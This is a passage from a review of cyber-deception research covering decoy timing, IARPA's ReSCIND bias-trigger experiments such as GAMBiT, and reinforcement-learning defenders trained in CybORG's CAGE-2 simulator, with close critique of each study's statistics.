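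Yang and Zhu tried this on a simulated company network with five steps between the public web server and the most valuable data. The available deceptions were a misleading banner and a more sophisticated set of fake data paths. They ran each scenario 200 times, with the attacker in the network for ten stages.

| Deception | How often the defender lost |
|---|---|
| None throughout | Always |
| Misleading banner throughout | More than half the time |
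| Fake data paths throughout | More than a quarter of the time |
| Two changes at the best times | Never |

When the attacker stayed for 20 stages, the defender could expect to lose with any of the three unchanging options, but could expect to gain with a single well-timed change. In the ten-stage version with one change allowed, the best plan was to introduce the fake data paths at the first or second stage. Introducing them later gave worse results, and using the banner instead was worse still. Some of the benefit of good timing therefore came from using the better deception early.

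Yang and Zhu took the general pattern of attacker behaviour from human experiments but chose the rewards and most of the probabilities themselves, so their results show that switching can help but don't show how much it would help on a real network. They also assume that a deception becomes useless once the attacker recognises it, which is doubtful. In the Tularosa study, decoys still hindered people who had been warned about deception. A defender who followed the model might therefore retire a deception that still worked.

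In practice, a defender also can't see what the attacker believes. The defender could estimate the window on a cyber range by measuring how long testers keep using a decoy before they abandon it, then plan to change the decoy somewhat earlier.

### Losing track of the attacker

Gonzalez, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Cyberdefense with Deception*, describe a complete system in which AI watches the network, cognitive models predict the attacker's next decision and a human defender chooses the response. They call it a vision of the future. One obstacle is that real intruders reveal far less about themselves than players in a game do.

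The Insider Attack Game gives the defender 100 decisions to learn from, while a real intruder may see only two or three warnings. Suppose that people who ignore warnings attack after 98% of them, those who half believe them attack after 70%, and the two types are equally common. The defender would need to see nine attacks in a row after warnings to be 95% sure that an intruder ignores them. By then, the intruder may well have the data. It is safer to start with a model of the average attacker and adjust it only slightly after a few observations.

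The person behind an intrusion can also change. If an intruder is caught on one machine and then hands the stolen account to a colleague, the traced model still includes a loss that the colleague never experienced. It will therefore predict too much caution, and the defender's next bluff may fail. A sudden run of wrong predictions is a reason to reset the model to the average. Cranford and colleagues acknowledge that attacks are difficult to attribute to one person, and suggest adapting to a group of attackers or a period of time instead.

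Outcomes are also harder to observe in a real network than in the game. In the game, players learn at once whether they have won or lost, and the defender sees the same result. In a real network, the defender may not know whether a stolen file was any use to the intruder, and the intruder may not know that an analyst was watching. An intruder who never notices being caught learns nothing from it, so the model should not record a loss. To teach the intruder to fear warnings, the defender has to make the consequence visible, for example by cutting off the connection, but can then no longer watch the intruder quietly.

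This makes false warnings riskier than they are in the game. A player who has stopped believing warnings keeps attacking, so losing when the warnings are true can restore their trust. An intruder who has found one false warning in a real network may never run into a true one. A defender with too few analysts to back up the warnings should therefore bluff rarely, even if the model predicts that the intruder will believe them.

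## Detecting and provoking biases during an intrusion

A defender who sees only a few of an intruder's decisions is unlikely to learn that person's habits from them alone. Some researchers instead look for biases that psychologists have already documented in people generally. A trigger is a planted feature meant to provoke such a bias, and a sensor is a way to infer the bias from the intruder's actions. If both worked, a defender could plant a trigger and choose the next decoy based on the intruder's reaction.

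### The ReSCIND programme

Most of this research comes from ReSCIND, IARPA's programme to exploit attackers' decision biases. ODNI, IARPA's parent office, announced the launch on 8 February 2024 in *IARPA Kicks Off Cybersecurity Research Focused on Attackers’ Psychology*. IARPA's *ReSCIND* names five lead teams, from Charles River Analytics, GrammaTech, Peraton Labs, Raytheon and SRI International. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and MITRE test their work. The teams have studied well over a dozen biases, most often loss aversion and errors in judging probability.

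Peraton's team, which includes Cleotilde Gonzalez, known for her work on instance-based learning, first tested whether familiar biases appear in hacking decisions. It gave 420 people with some knowledge of security standard psychology questions and versions of them rewritten as choices in a cyberattack. According to IARPA's *ReSCIND Performer HSR Dataset Cover Sheet General Cyber CogVuln Study (PsyCCDef)* (2025), 81% of the biases carried over to the cyberattack versions, and 60% of the triggers had a medium or large effect.

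A second survey placed such choices within the story of an attack, and the answers varied with the setting. IARPA's *ReSCIND Performer HSR Dataset Cover Sheet Situated Cyber CogVuln Study (PsyCCDef)* (2025) reports that the same trick drew biased answers 74% of the time in a question about email, but 54% in a question about replies from machines. The 111 participants also took fewer risks late in the attack than early on, even when the choices were similar. A trigger that works early in an attack may therefore fail later.

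IARPA planned ReSCIND as a 45-month programme in three phases, which would take it into 2027, but at least two teams write as though their part is over. Charles River Analytics' *How cyberpsychology is shaping the future of cyber defense* describes a completed $6.1 million project and a search for a larger programme to continue it. Fry, in *The Cyberpsychology of Hackers*, says that GrammaTech "recently led" a team and is now looking at uses such as detecting insider threats.

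### The GAMBiT experiments

Raytheon's team ran the experiments with the most detailed published results, under the name GAMBiT (Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats).

| Round | Dates | Triggers in the network | People who finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | July to September 2024 | Yes | 19 |
| 2 | November 2024 to January 2025 | No (control) | 20 |
| 3 | February to March 2025 | Yes, in busier places | 22 |

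*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) describes the set-up and the data, but lists 20 participants in the third round. The table's figure of 22 comes from the results paper and matches IARPA's *ReSCIND Data Sets*.

Each participant spent two eight-hour days attacking a private copy of a company network. The network had 38 virtual machines, 13 of which formed the only complete route to the deepest targets. Simulated employees browsed the web and sent emails. Everyone started from the same Linux machine with the same tools. Their orders were to break in and steal valuable data, and they received new goals every four hours.

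The researchers recorded keystrokes, commands, network traffic, and alerts from Suricata, an intrusion detection program. Participants kept notes as they worked and reported every hour which techniques they had tried. Before starting, they filled in questionnaires on personality, willingness to take risks, reflective thinking, and resistance to framing effects (changes in a person's choice caused by wording it as a gain or a loss).

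The second and third rounds shared one pool of recruits. Of 238 people who showed interest, 73 passed a skills test, 64 got a slot and 42 finished. The published figures do not separate those who never turned up from those who quit partway, so it is unclear whether the triggers caused anyone to quit.

### From log entries to a bias

GAMBiT used two main kinds of sensor. The simpler kind is a set of rules tied to one trigger. Experts decide in advance how a rational attacker and a biased attacker would each respond to the trigger, then list the commands that would indicate each response. A program counts those commands in the logs.

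The other kind needs no trigger, and can in principle run throughout an intrusion.

1. Suricata raises alerts about the attacker's network traffic.
2. A language model (first GPT-4, later a smaller model) translates the alerts into ATT&CK techniques, using a mapping that experts have checked.
3. Further rules add context, such as the target and whether the attempt succeeded.
4. A theory-of-mind agent uses the results to update its estimates for five biases.

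The team checked step 2 for invented entries by auditing the data of ten participants, and adjusted the mapping until a recheck of a third of them found none. This tests the translation, but not the diagnosis in step 4. The design also scales the five bias estimates to add up to 1 before the defender uses them, so even an attacker with no bias would average 20% across the five.

*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* gives figures for the five triggers that participants encountered most often.

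| Trigger | Intended bias | Encountered it | Interacted with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes mentioning a password | Loss aversion | 17 | 12 |
| Fake administrator accounts | Base-rate neglect | 13 | 9 |
| Password-protected decoy | Sunk cost | 18 | 10 |
| Altered commands that lead nowhere | Confirmation bias, sunk cost | 14 | 8 |
| Files with eye-catching names | Availability | 10 | 6 |

### Loss aversion

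To trigger loss aversion, the designers used a text file supposedly left by an earlier attacker. It mentioned both login details for an account with access to protected data and a slower but more reliable exploit. The designers expected a loss-averse attacker to see the slower route as a loss of time and try the login at once, despite a higher risk of detection. They classified immediate login attempts as biased and preparations for the slower exploit as rational.

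The file was meant to lead people to a machine called site-proxy, which received a significantly larger share of the attack techniques in the third round than in the control round (p < 0.01). The trigger was also one of the two that people spent the most time on.

This is good evidence that the file attracted attackers, but poor evidence of loss aversion. Penetration testers routinely try passwords they find, and doing so takes seconds. The experiment compared a network containing a tempting file with a control network that had no such file, so any honeytoken might have had the same effect.

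The sensors also disagree about what a loss-averse attacker does. The trigger's rules look for someone who takes a risky shortcut. The theory-of-mind agent looks for someone who avoids actions that are likely to be detected, so one hasty login could count as loss-averse under the first and as the opposite under the second. (The published description of the agent's update is itself garbled: it has both high-risk and low-risk actions raising the estimate.)

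*Quantifying Loss Aversion in Cyber Adversaries via LLM Analysis* (Hans, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) used a third definition. They reasoned that people who hate losing things will work hard to keep their access to a captured machine, which is called persistence, for example by changing how the machine checks passwords. By contrast, the theory-of-mind agent treats setting up persistence as risky, and therefore as a sign of less loss aversion.

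Hans and colleagues used GPT-4o to divide attackers' notes into actions and identify the persistence techniques. It found about 14 per person, ranging from 6 to 27. People who described themselves as less willing to take risks used more of them, but the correlation was just short of significance (r = −0.43, p = 0.065). In a regression with several predictors, the risk score was significant (p = 0.045), but the model as a whole was not (p = 0.133). The two questionnaire scores for resistance to framing, which relate more closely to loss aversion than the risk score does, did not predict how many techniques people used. The paper reports 17 participants, but its test statistics fit a sample of 19.

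ReSCIND's own testers got a weak result too. In March and April 2025 they ran a hacking contest with 26 people, with two challenges designed around loss aversion and one around base-rate neglect. IARPA's *ReSCIND Performer HSR Dataset Cover Sheet* (2025) reports "limited susceptibility" to the version of loss aversion that threatened a loss. The sample was too small to support or even examine most of the hypotheses. Charles River Analytics, by contrast, counts its loss-aversion study among its two most effective. Attackers in that study made some gains and then risked losing them, which is closer to the textbook bias than a file of passwords is. But the company's account contains no effect sizes, and IARPA lists only 34 participants for that task.

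### Ambiguity aversion

Unlike loss aversion, which concerns the size of a loss, ambiguity aversion is a dislike of not knowing the odds. Offered a prize for drawing a red ball, most people prefer an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls to one with 100 balls in an unknown mixture. *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies* (Carney, Hans and colleagues, 2025) argues that intruders usually don't know the odds they face. An ambiguity-averse intruder should attack a well-documented Windows service and avoid a program that the company wrote for itself.

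GAMBiT had no trigger for this bias, so Carney and colleagues searched the existing data for signs of it. A language model converted notes and network logs into a sequence of techniques. A theory-of-mind agent then used the novelty of the target, the complexity of the technique and how inconsistently the technique had worked before to judge how uncertain each situation was. An attacker's score for the bias rose when they chose a safe option over a more promising but uncertain one.

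| Sensor | Average estimate | Estimates above 0.5 | Highest estimates during |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity aversion | 0.21 | 15% | Exploring the network |
| Loss aversion | 0.44 | None | Spreading to other machines |

These figures cover 1,583 observations from 29 people. They show that the two sensors respond to different things, but not that either is accurate, because the study had no independent measure of ambiguity aversion to check them against. Carney and colleagues say that loss aversion explained more of the behaviour, but they compared only the sensors' estimates, and a sensor that always reported 0.44 would have had the same average.

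The researchers suspect that the exercise gave participants little reason to fear unfamiliar systems, because a failed exploit lost them only some time. They propose a new experiment that would throw participants out of the network if they failed against an unfamiliar system.

### Base-rate neglect

People neglect base rates when they judge a case by its details and ignore how common such cases are. For example, many people guess that a quiet man who loves books is a librarian, although there are far more shop workers than librarians.

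GAMBiT's trigger was several accounts with names ending in "-adm". They belonged to a user group that normally has administrator powers, but the defenders had removed those powers in the configuration files. The rules classified trying to use the accounts straight away as biased, and checking their actual permissions first as rational.

Attackers who tried the trigger spent a relatively long time on it. But the researchers found no significant change in how often attackers used administrator accounts or in how long they took to first try to raise their privileges.

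The trigger may not test the intended bias. On most networks, accounts in that group do have administrator powers, so an attacker who assumes the same of these accounts is relying on the base rate. The theory-of-mind agent has a similar problem. It detects base-rate neglect when an attacker repeats something that worked or drops something that failed, but competent intruders routinely do both.

GrammaTech's sensor used a task that involved inspecting pages of information about several machines. According to the formulas in IARPA's *ReSCIND Performer HSR Dataset Cover Sheet* for that study, participants counted as biased if they opened five pages or fewer, looked at one machine's entries no more than another's, or gave a wrong answer. Someone who read everything carefully and still got the answer wrong would therefore count as biased. Fry lists base-rate neglect among the less promising biases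 for defence.

### Sunk cost

The sunk-cost fallacy means continuing with something because of what you have already put into it, like sitting through a bad film because the ticket was expensive. GAMBiT planted a decoy protected by a password that attackers could spend hours trying to guess. It also altered some commands so that they closed the attacker's session, in the hope that attackers would keep logging back in.

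The theory-of-mind agent assumes that an attacker continues with a machine as long as

expected reward ≥ −λ × sunk cost

λ measures the strength of the bias. Suppose that further work on a machine has an expected reward of −3 points, and that the attacker has already spent 10 points on it. With λ at zero they stop, because −3 is below zero, but with λ at 0.5 they continue, because −3 is above −0.5 × 10 = −5. The agent raises its estimate of λ when it sees an attacker return to a machine with a negative expected reward.

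The agent has to guess what reward the attacker expects, which is difficult. An intruder who believes that a locked file contains the payroll has good reason to keep trying to open it, and earlier failures may have ruled out many passwords. If the file is a decoy, the agent would record a fallacy when the intruder only holds the false belief that the decoy was meant to create.

GAMBiT found no increase in logins from the altered commands. The locked decoy file was associated with fewer alerts, possibly because attackers can try to crack it on their own machines, which creates no network activity. Such a decoy might still delay attackers, but a defender who wants to detect them should choose something else.

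GrammaTech was more positive, and Fry includes sunk cost among the biases most useful to defenders. GrammaTech's sensor required a participant to complete more than three easy tasks and spend more than a set time on a hard one. But GrammaTech counted the trigger as having worked if the participant attempted the hard task, which people do for many reasons.

### Effects on the whole attack

The results for single triggers are mixed, but GAMBiT's combined results look stronger. The team ranked progress from 1 (the entry point) to 12 (the deepest targets). Most people never got past rank 2, but the control group had a higher median than either group with triggers. The difference among the three groups was barely significant (p = 0.0495).

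The clearest result is that attackers were diverted from the route to the targets. In the control round, 68% of commands went to machines on that route, compared with 50% in the third round (p = 0.003). One sentence in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* reverses this result, but the averages and the rest of the paper support it. Attackers who faced triggers also set off more Suricata alerts on an early machine that held several triggers (p = 0.038).

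With about 20 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. It could easily have missed a useful trigger, and the effects that reached significance are probably overestimated. The researchers also made many comparisons and say they report only a selection of the diversion measures. If we correct for just the three outcomes above, the significance threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.017, and only the effect on diversion remains significant.

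The groups also took part months apart, and the team improved its recording equipment between rounds. Stronger volunteers in the control round could have produced some of the difference in progress. Running both versions of the network in the same weeks and randomly assigning each participant to one would have removed this doubt at no extra cost.

### Representativeness in hacking contests

SRI's team used short contests, which are cheaper and can attract more people. SRI's *ASCEND* reports 327 participants from 59 countries across all its events. The case study by Hitaj and colleagues covers two of these events and tests representativeness, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits the examples at hand.

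In each of two challenges, participants had to find a flag on a website with two pages, only one of which was vulnerable. Each person played one challenge after seeing a misleading log of vague error messages and the other without a log, so nobody solved the same puzzle twice. In one challenge, half of the log entries mentioned the harmless "admin" page and a tenth mentioned the vulnerable "upload" page. In the other, the pages had the neutral names "cat" and "dog", and the log mentioned the harmless page twice as often as the vulnerable one.

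Hitaj and colleagues predicted that the log would send people to the wrong page first. The log had no significant effect on the first choice in either challenge at either conference. They then looked at time and found two differences in the cat-and-dog challenge. At the smaller event, people who saw the misleading log spent an average of 31 seconds on the harmless page instead of 10 (p = 0.016), which is the 21-second difference mentioned earlier. At the larger event, people who saw it spent 6 seconds on the vulnerable page instead of 17 (p = 0.008).

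Neither difference is reliable. The smaller event had 16 players, and their times varied so widely that a comparison of 16 people could hardly give p = 0.016, so the test seems to have counted each page visit as a separate observation. Less time on the vulnerable page could mean that the log distracted people, or that they solved the puzzle faster. The researchers call the results "slightly contradictory", although they present the trigger in their abstract as an effective defence.

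*A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security* (2025), another contest study, found that many participants showed "satisfaction of search", the tendency to stop looking after finding one thing, and that this significantly affected their success. A defender could exploit this tendency by leaving a minor flaw where intruders will find it first. *Evidence of Cognitive Biases in Capture-the-Flag Cybersecurity Competitions* (2025) argues that planted manipulations and interruptions make such experiments less realistic.

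### A null result for triggers and expertise

If triggers change how attackers think, they might also change the techniques attackers use. Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, looked for this effect in data from 33 GAMBiT participants, 17 from the control round and 16 from the third round. A language model sorted the participants' Suricata alerts into 1,964 uses of 11 types of technique, and 71% of these uses were reconnaissance.

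| Predictor | Result |
|---|---|
| Triggers in the network | Not significant (p = 0.189) |
| Expert or less expert group | Not significant (p = 0.584) |
| Four questionnaire scores, by technique | All significant (p ≤ 0.001) |

For example, with each standard deviation increase in reflective thinking scores, people did 2.3 times as much lateral movement relative to reconnaissance. Kim and colleagues conclude that attackers' psychology may influence their choice of techniques more than training or experience does.

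That comparison was uneven because the statistical model gave each questionnaire 11 terms, one for every type of technique, but gave the triggers and expertise only one term each. Those single terms tested whether the triggers or expertise changed the total amount of activity. If the triggers had led people to scan less and steal more passwords, the model could have missed the change.

The questionnaire effects are also weaker than they look. The counts varied 3.64 times as much as the model assumed. In a model of this kind, that extra variation normally makes the margins of error too small, although Kim and colleagues write that it makes their tests more conservative. A common rough correction multiplies the margins by the square root of 3.64, or about 1.9. With that correction, none of the 12 individual effects they report would be significant, and only two of the four questionnaires would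 still have a significant effect overall.

The null result is compatible with GAMBiT's finding on diversion, because attackers could use the same techniques on the wrong machines. It fits less well with the claim that triggers make attackers easier to detect. Alerts rose on one machine full of triggers, but the number of techniques that alerts revealed across the network did not change significantly.

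### Bias or good sense

Diversion is the best-supported effect, but it does not require a bias. Adding anything interesting to a network gives attackers more places to spend their time, as the ordinary honeypots in the Tularosa study did. To show that provoking a bias adds to this effect, an experiment needs a third group whose network contains equally tempting decoys without the feature meant to provoke the bias. If the notes file works as well without the choice between a fast route and a slow one, loss aversion does not explain its effect.

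Without a control group, GrammaTech's test would have seemed to trigger the endowment effect, people's tendency to overvalue what they already own. The team gave some participants the login details for a machine and watched whether they would stay with it or switch to another. They overwhelmingly stayed, but so did the control group, so Fry reports that the result did not match the usual findings on the effect.

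Peraton's team has since moved its survey questions onto a cyber range, with a control version of each scenario. In the first scenario, people who faced triggers took an average of 15 hours and the control group took 4, according to IARPA's *ReSCIND Performer HSR Dataset Cover Sheet* for that study. In the second, the averages were about 7 and 6 hours. The groups had only 11 to 16 people, so one or two who left the exercise open overnight could have produced the 15-hour average.

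Questionnaires could help validate the sensors, since readings from a risk-taking sensor should match what people report about themselves, but so far the agreement is inconsistent. In Peraton's survey of 420 people, the largest of these samples, most correlations between biases and self-reported traits were not significant. Results also depend heavily on the data source. GPT-4o found about 14 persistence techniques per person in attackers' notes, but in the Suricata alerts that Kim and colleagues used, only one of 33 people showed any. The two analyses cover different exercises, and alerts miss much of what happens inside a machine, but a defender will have the alerts and not the intruder's notes.

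A defender can still use the planted items. A file with a fake password can raise an alert whether the person who tries it is loss-averse or just thorough. Knowing an intruder's biases becomes essential when the defender wants to give different intruders different decoys. GAMBiT could not test such tailoring because its triggers were fixed before each attack began. Carney and colleagues consider tailoring the definitive test of their sensor. A defending program would have to act on the sensor's reading, and the attacker's behaviour would have to change as predicted.

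## Training AI defenders against modelled attackers

A program that chooses its own decoys has to learn which responses work. Researchers usually train it by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions and gradually comes to prefer those that score well. This takes more practice games than human attackers could play or a realistic copy of a network could feasibly run. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) cites a set-up with a few virtual machines in which one training game took 20 to 30 minutes. At that pace, a million games would take about 40 to 60 years. Most AI defenders therefore train in fast simulators against simulated attackers, and learn whatever works against those attackers.

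### The training loop in CybORG

CybORG is a simulator built for this purpose, and the CAGE challenges are public competitions that use it. The second, CAGE-2, has become the most popular benchmark for AI defenders, according to *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (Hammar, Dhir and Stadler, 2024). By then, researchers had tried more than 30 methods on it. CAGE-2's simulated network has three parts: ordinary users' machines, the company's main servers, and a section containing the critical operational server.

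Training repeats the same loop many thousands of times.

1. The simulator resets the network and selects an attacker.
2. The defender receives a row of ones and zeros, with a fixed group of digits for each machine. The digits record signs of an attack, but the simulator misses some attacks and flags some harmless activity by simulated employees.
3. The defender chooses one action. It can do nothing, monitor the whole network, analyse a machine, remove malware, restore a machine to a clean state or start one of seven decoy services on a machine.
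4. The attacker scans, exploits a machine, gains higher privileges on it or disrupts it.
5. The defender loses points according to how much access the attacker has to each machine. Restoring a machine costs extra points, because it interrupts the service.
6. The learning algorithm adjusts the defender so that actions that led to smaller losses become more likely.

A perfect score is zero, which means the attacker never gained a foothold and the defender never restored a machine. The decoys are honeypots, which are fake services on real machines.

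CAGE-2 normally uses two scripted attackers. BLine, which some papers call Beeline, knows the network in advance and heads straight for the operational server. Meander has to explore, and tries to take over every machine in one part of the network before moving to the next. A defender that does nothing loses 219 points to BLine in 30 turns, but only 39 to Meander. After 100 turns the losses are 1,134 and 972, so Meander is slower but eventually does almost as much damage.

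Neither script models whether an attacker believes a service is fake or grows more suspicious after hitting a decoy. A defender can learn from them where a decoy blocks the route, but not what would make a decoy convincing to a person.

### A small change in the attacker

Wolk and colleagues entered six defenders in the competition. All used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the defender's policy in small steps. Their best entry, in which 37 trained models voted on each action, came second. The winning team trained one policy against each of the two scripted attackers and a third to choose between them. That suits a competition with two known attackers, but both policies may be wrong for any other attacker.

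To test this kind of problem, Wolk and colleagues changed one rule in Meander. The original never attacks a machine it has already exploited, unless its last attempt failed. The new version, RandomMeander, may attack any machine it knows about, so it wastes turns on machines it already controls but can also retake those it has lost. The table gives average points lost in 100 turns.

| Defender | BLine | Meander | RandomMeander |
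|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 1,134 | 972 | 794 |
| Restores machines by a fixed rule | 184 | 193 | 175 |
| Vote of 37 models | 11.5 | 19.5 | 26.8 |
| Trained on one attacker after another | 19.8 | 18.2 | 24.7 |
| Single PPO model | 17.0 | 22.8 | 37.5 |
| Separate models for action and target | 17.7 | 57.9 | 42.1 |

RandomMeander is the weaker attacker, as the first two rows of the table show. Yet five of the six trained defenders lost more to it than to Meander, including three of the four in the table. The single PPO model's losses rose by about 65%. The exception was the defender with separate models for action and target, which had done worst against Meander. Wolk and colleagues think the others struggled because they had never seen an attacker retake a lost machine.

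The failure was relative, since the 37 models voting together prevented about 97% of the damage that RandomMeander did to a passive defender. But changing one rule is a much milder test than facing a new human intruder. These defenders had also trained on two attackers, and a defender trained on only one would probably have adapted worse. Wolk and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which defenders did well against fixed attackers but worse against an attacker that used reinforcement learning.

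The mix of opponents in training also affected the results. The defender trained on one attacker after another had spent more of its training on Meander. At 100 turns, it did better against Meander than any of the other five defenders and worse against BLine.

### A small change in the network

Changing the network caused more trouble. In one test, Wolk and colleagues swapped the names and operating systems of two servers but left the attacker's route unchanged. The 37-model defender's total loss across all the competition's game lengths rose from 57 to 172 points. This was partly because each type of decoy works only on certain operating systems, and the defender had learned which type to start on each named server. The fixed restoring rule's total loss stayed about the same, but it was still far higher, at more than 800 points.

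Adding new routes between existing machines did less harm, raising the same defender's loss to 71. Wolk and colleagues consider this the more realistic mismatch, because a company usually knows what its servers run but may not know every route an intruder could take.

The defender has difficulty with new networks partly because it sees a row of digits, each describing one particular machine. It therefore learns facts about those machines and not about servers in general. Wolk and colleagues cite research in which broader descriptions, such as the percentage of machines the attacker controls, carried over to new networks much better.

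Hammar and colleagues avoid lengthy training. Their program contains a model of CAGE-2, including the state of each machine (unknown to the attacker, known, scanned, compromised or fully controlled) and the decoys running on it. At each turn, the program searches through possible futures and picks the most promising action. They prove that this choice approaches the best possible one as search time increases, and in tests the program matched the leading trained defenders with less than 15 seconds of search. But the proof applies only to the network and attacker in the model, so the program's plan may work poorly against a real attacker who behaves differently.

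### How people defend the same network

People also learn to exploit a predictable attacker. Prebot, Du and Gonzalez (2023), in *Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games*, turned a smaller CAGE network of seven machines into an online game. The 120 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, each played seven games of 25 turns against either Beeline or Meander. They could monitor, analyse, remove and restore, but had no decoys.

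| Average per game | Beeline | Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 56 | 35 |
| Points a passive defender would lose | 160 | 100 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Turns needed to recover the server | 2.75 | 1.31 |

Beeline did more damage only because it is capable of more damage. In both groups, people lost about 35% of what a passive defender would have lost against the same attacker.

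The two groups differed more in how they learned. Over the seven games, losses and disruptions fell against Beeline but did not fall significantly against Meander. Prebot and colleagues suggest that Beeline's short, consistent route made its next move easier to predict. Participants who faced it acted in advance more and more often, for example by clearing a machine just before Beeline could take it over. People who did more of this lost fewer points overall. The researchers acknowledge that part of the improvement may simply reflect the high early losses to Beeline, which left more room to improve.

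Participants with more security experience spent more turns analysing machines and tended to lose slightly more points. The correlation was weak, and the game rewarded quick action more than careful investigation, so the result is poor evidence of how professionals perform at work.

### Cognitive models as defenders

An IBL model can play the defender as well as the attacker. In *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game* (Du, Prebot and Gonzalez, 2024), each of the defender model's memories held the activity and apparent compromise of every machine, the turn number, the action taken and its result.

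Du and colleagues ran 40 simulated defenders for 2,000 games in each of four conditions, with each of the two scripts tested with and without ordinary users. They compared the runs without ordinary users with the results of the 120 human players. People and models both lost more to Beeline than to Meander at first, but also improved more against Beeline. People, who had only seven games, learned more efficiently than the models.

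The resemblance is weak evidence that the model makes decisions the way a human defender does. Beeline does more damage and takes nearly the same route every time, so almost any program that learns would start badly against it and then improve. The comparison needs a second learning program, such as one trained with PPO, to show whether the IBL model's curve is closer to the human curve than another learner's would be. The comparison also covers only group averages. Du and colleagues plan to trace individual players' decisions, which would be a much stricter test.

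People probably learned faster because they knew from the instructions that the operational server mattered most and that the attacker had to work towards it, whereas the model had to learn the value of each action from experience. A defender for a new network needs some of that general knowledge from the start, because it can't let hundreds of real intrusions succeed while it learns.

### Attackers that learn from experience

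A cognitive model may be more useful as the opponent. *A Cyber-War Between Bots* (Du, Prebot and colleagues, 2023) compared an IBL attacker with a carefully designed, efficient but deterministic attacker. Both tried to reach the operational server in a simulated network, and the paper concluded that the IBL attacker could be harder to defend against.

This can happen because the best route through a network stops being the best once the defender blocks it. Suppose three routes to the payroll server would succeed 90%, 70% and 60% of the time when undefended, and the defender can completely block one at a time. An attacker that always takes the first route wins 90% of the time until the defender notices the pattern and blocks that route, after which it never wins. An attacker that learns from its losses switches to the second route and wins 70% of the time until the defender blocks that one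 instead. By then, its memory of failing on the first route may have faded enough for it to try that route again.

An IBL attacker is also hard to predict from one attempt to the next, because its recall is partly random. Consistent with this explanation, human defenders improved against the attacker whose moves they could anticipate. But a model that is hard to beat can still be unrealistic. To prepare defenders for human attackers, it must also match the choices people make when attacking the same network, including their mistakes.

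Defenders can also plan around particular mistakes. Shinde describes a defender that models an attacker's beliefs, including how confirmation bias and the fundamental attribution error distort them. The latter is the tendency to explain someone's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. For example, an intruder might blame a careless administrator for a sloppy configuration that the defender set up deliberately. In simulations, the defender kept the attacker busy for longer by inducing this error, and so had more time to work out the attacker's goal. However, the simulated attackers had the biases built in, so the results show only that a defender can exploit these errors if intruders make them.

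### Self-play

In self-play, attacker and defender learn together, each practising against the latest version of the other. *Learning to Play an Adaptive Cyber Deception Game* (Du, Song and colleagues, 2022) applied self-play to a game mainly about deception. The game takes place on a network of positions, each with a value, linked by connections that represent possible attacks. The attacker sees only the connections leading out of its current position.

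In each round, the defender can, within its budget, change the apparent value of any unoccupied position, hide a real connection, add a fake one and monitor a real one. Each measure lasts one round. An attacker that tries a fake connection is caught and loses 10 points, but keeps the value it has already collected. The attacker's location is available to the defender only some of the time, so both programs use a type of neural network that retains information from earlier observations.

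After 100,000 training games, the researchers compared the self-play defender with a simple rule that first makes the most valuable position look like the others, then uses the rest of the budget on a random measure. They tested both against six attackers. Three treated the displayed network as real, while the other three had the true values and could tell real connections from fake ones. The self-play defender did better than the rule against all six, although both defenders lost more to the attackers that had the true values.

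Du and colleagues also measured exploitability, which is how much the two sides could gain in total if each switched to its best reply to the other's policy. Suppose the best possible attacker would win an average of 3 points against this defender, and the best possible defender would hold this attacker to an average of 1 point. Exploitability is then 3 − 1 = 2. In a Nash equilibrium it is zero. The self-play pair had fairly low exploitability.

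Finding the true best reply was too difficult, so the researchers froze each policy and trained a new opponent against it for a million games. A stronger opponent might have found more weaknesses, so the measured value is a minimum. The procedure is still a good way to test any AI defender, because it searches for the attacker that the defender is least prepared for.

The main gain over the simple rule is that the defender can respond to where the attacker is and what it has seen, and save its budget for when it matters. However, the rule was not hard to beat, because it acted partly at random. The network also had only four positions and five connections. Each position was worth at most 2 points, so an attacker that collected everything would have had at most 8 points, less than the penalty for being caught.

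Self-play may be harder to use on larger networks. Wolk and colleagues cite a study in which self-play with a pool of opponents had difficulty converging on an optimal policy. Self-play also trains the defender against an attacker that has practised extensively against it. A human intruder may have had no such practice, and may make simple mistakes that the training attacker stopped making thousands of games earlier.

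### People and programs against a learning attacker

Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026), in *Bounded Reasoning*, pitted human and automated defenders against the same kind of learning attacker: a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the long-term reward of each possible action. In cognitive hierarchy terms, this attacker is at level 0 because it learns from its own rewards but does not model the defender. A level-1 defender predicts what such an attacker will do and responds to it.

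The 80 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, worked in software and IT services. In each of 40 rounds, they chose one of six points in a cloud network to protect while the attacker chose one to attack. The attacker succeeded only if it chose a point that the participant had left unprotected. Half of the participants saw the possible payoffs and the result of each round. The other half also saw the level-1 model's forecasts of the attacker's movements. Two automated DQN defenders, one with the level-1 model and one without, played the same game.

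The forecasts made no reliable difference. People who saw them protected 85.9% of the data by value, and the others protected 85.3% (p = 0.33). With 40 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only fairly large effects. Aref and colleagues also let participants choose which version to sign up for, so the groups may have differed from the start.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because the attacker could take at most one of the six points in each round. If attacker and defender both chose at random, the defender would on average protect

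1 − (5/6 × 1/6) ≈ 86%

of the data, whatever the individual points were worth. The human averages were about the same. That does not prove that people were guessing, because the attacker became less random as it learned. It chose at random about 66% of the time in the first ten rounds and 8% in the last ten. But a measure on which random play scores 86% can hardly distinguish a good defender from a bad one.

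In the last ten rounds, both human groups had slightly higher average scores than both automated defenders. This doesn't show that people outperform trained AI, because the automated defenders were learning from scratch during the same 40 rounds and chose many of their early moves at random. The scores also overlapped widely, and Aref and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive only.

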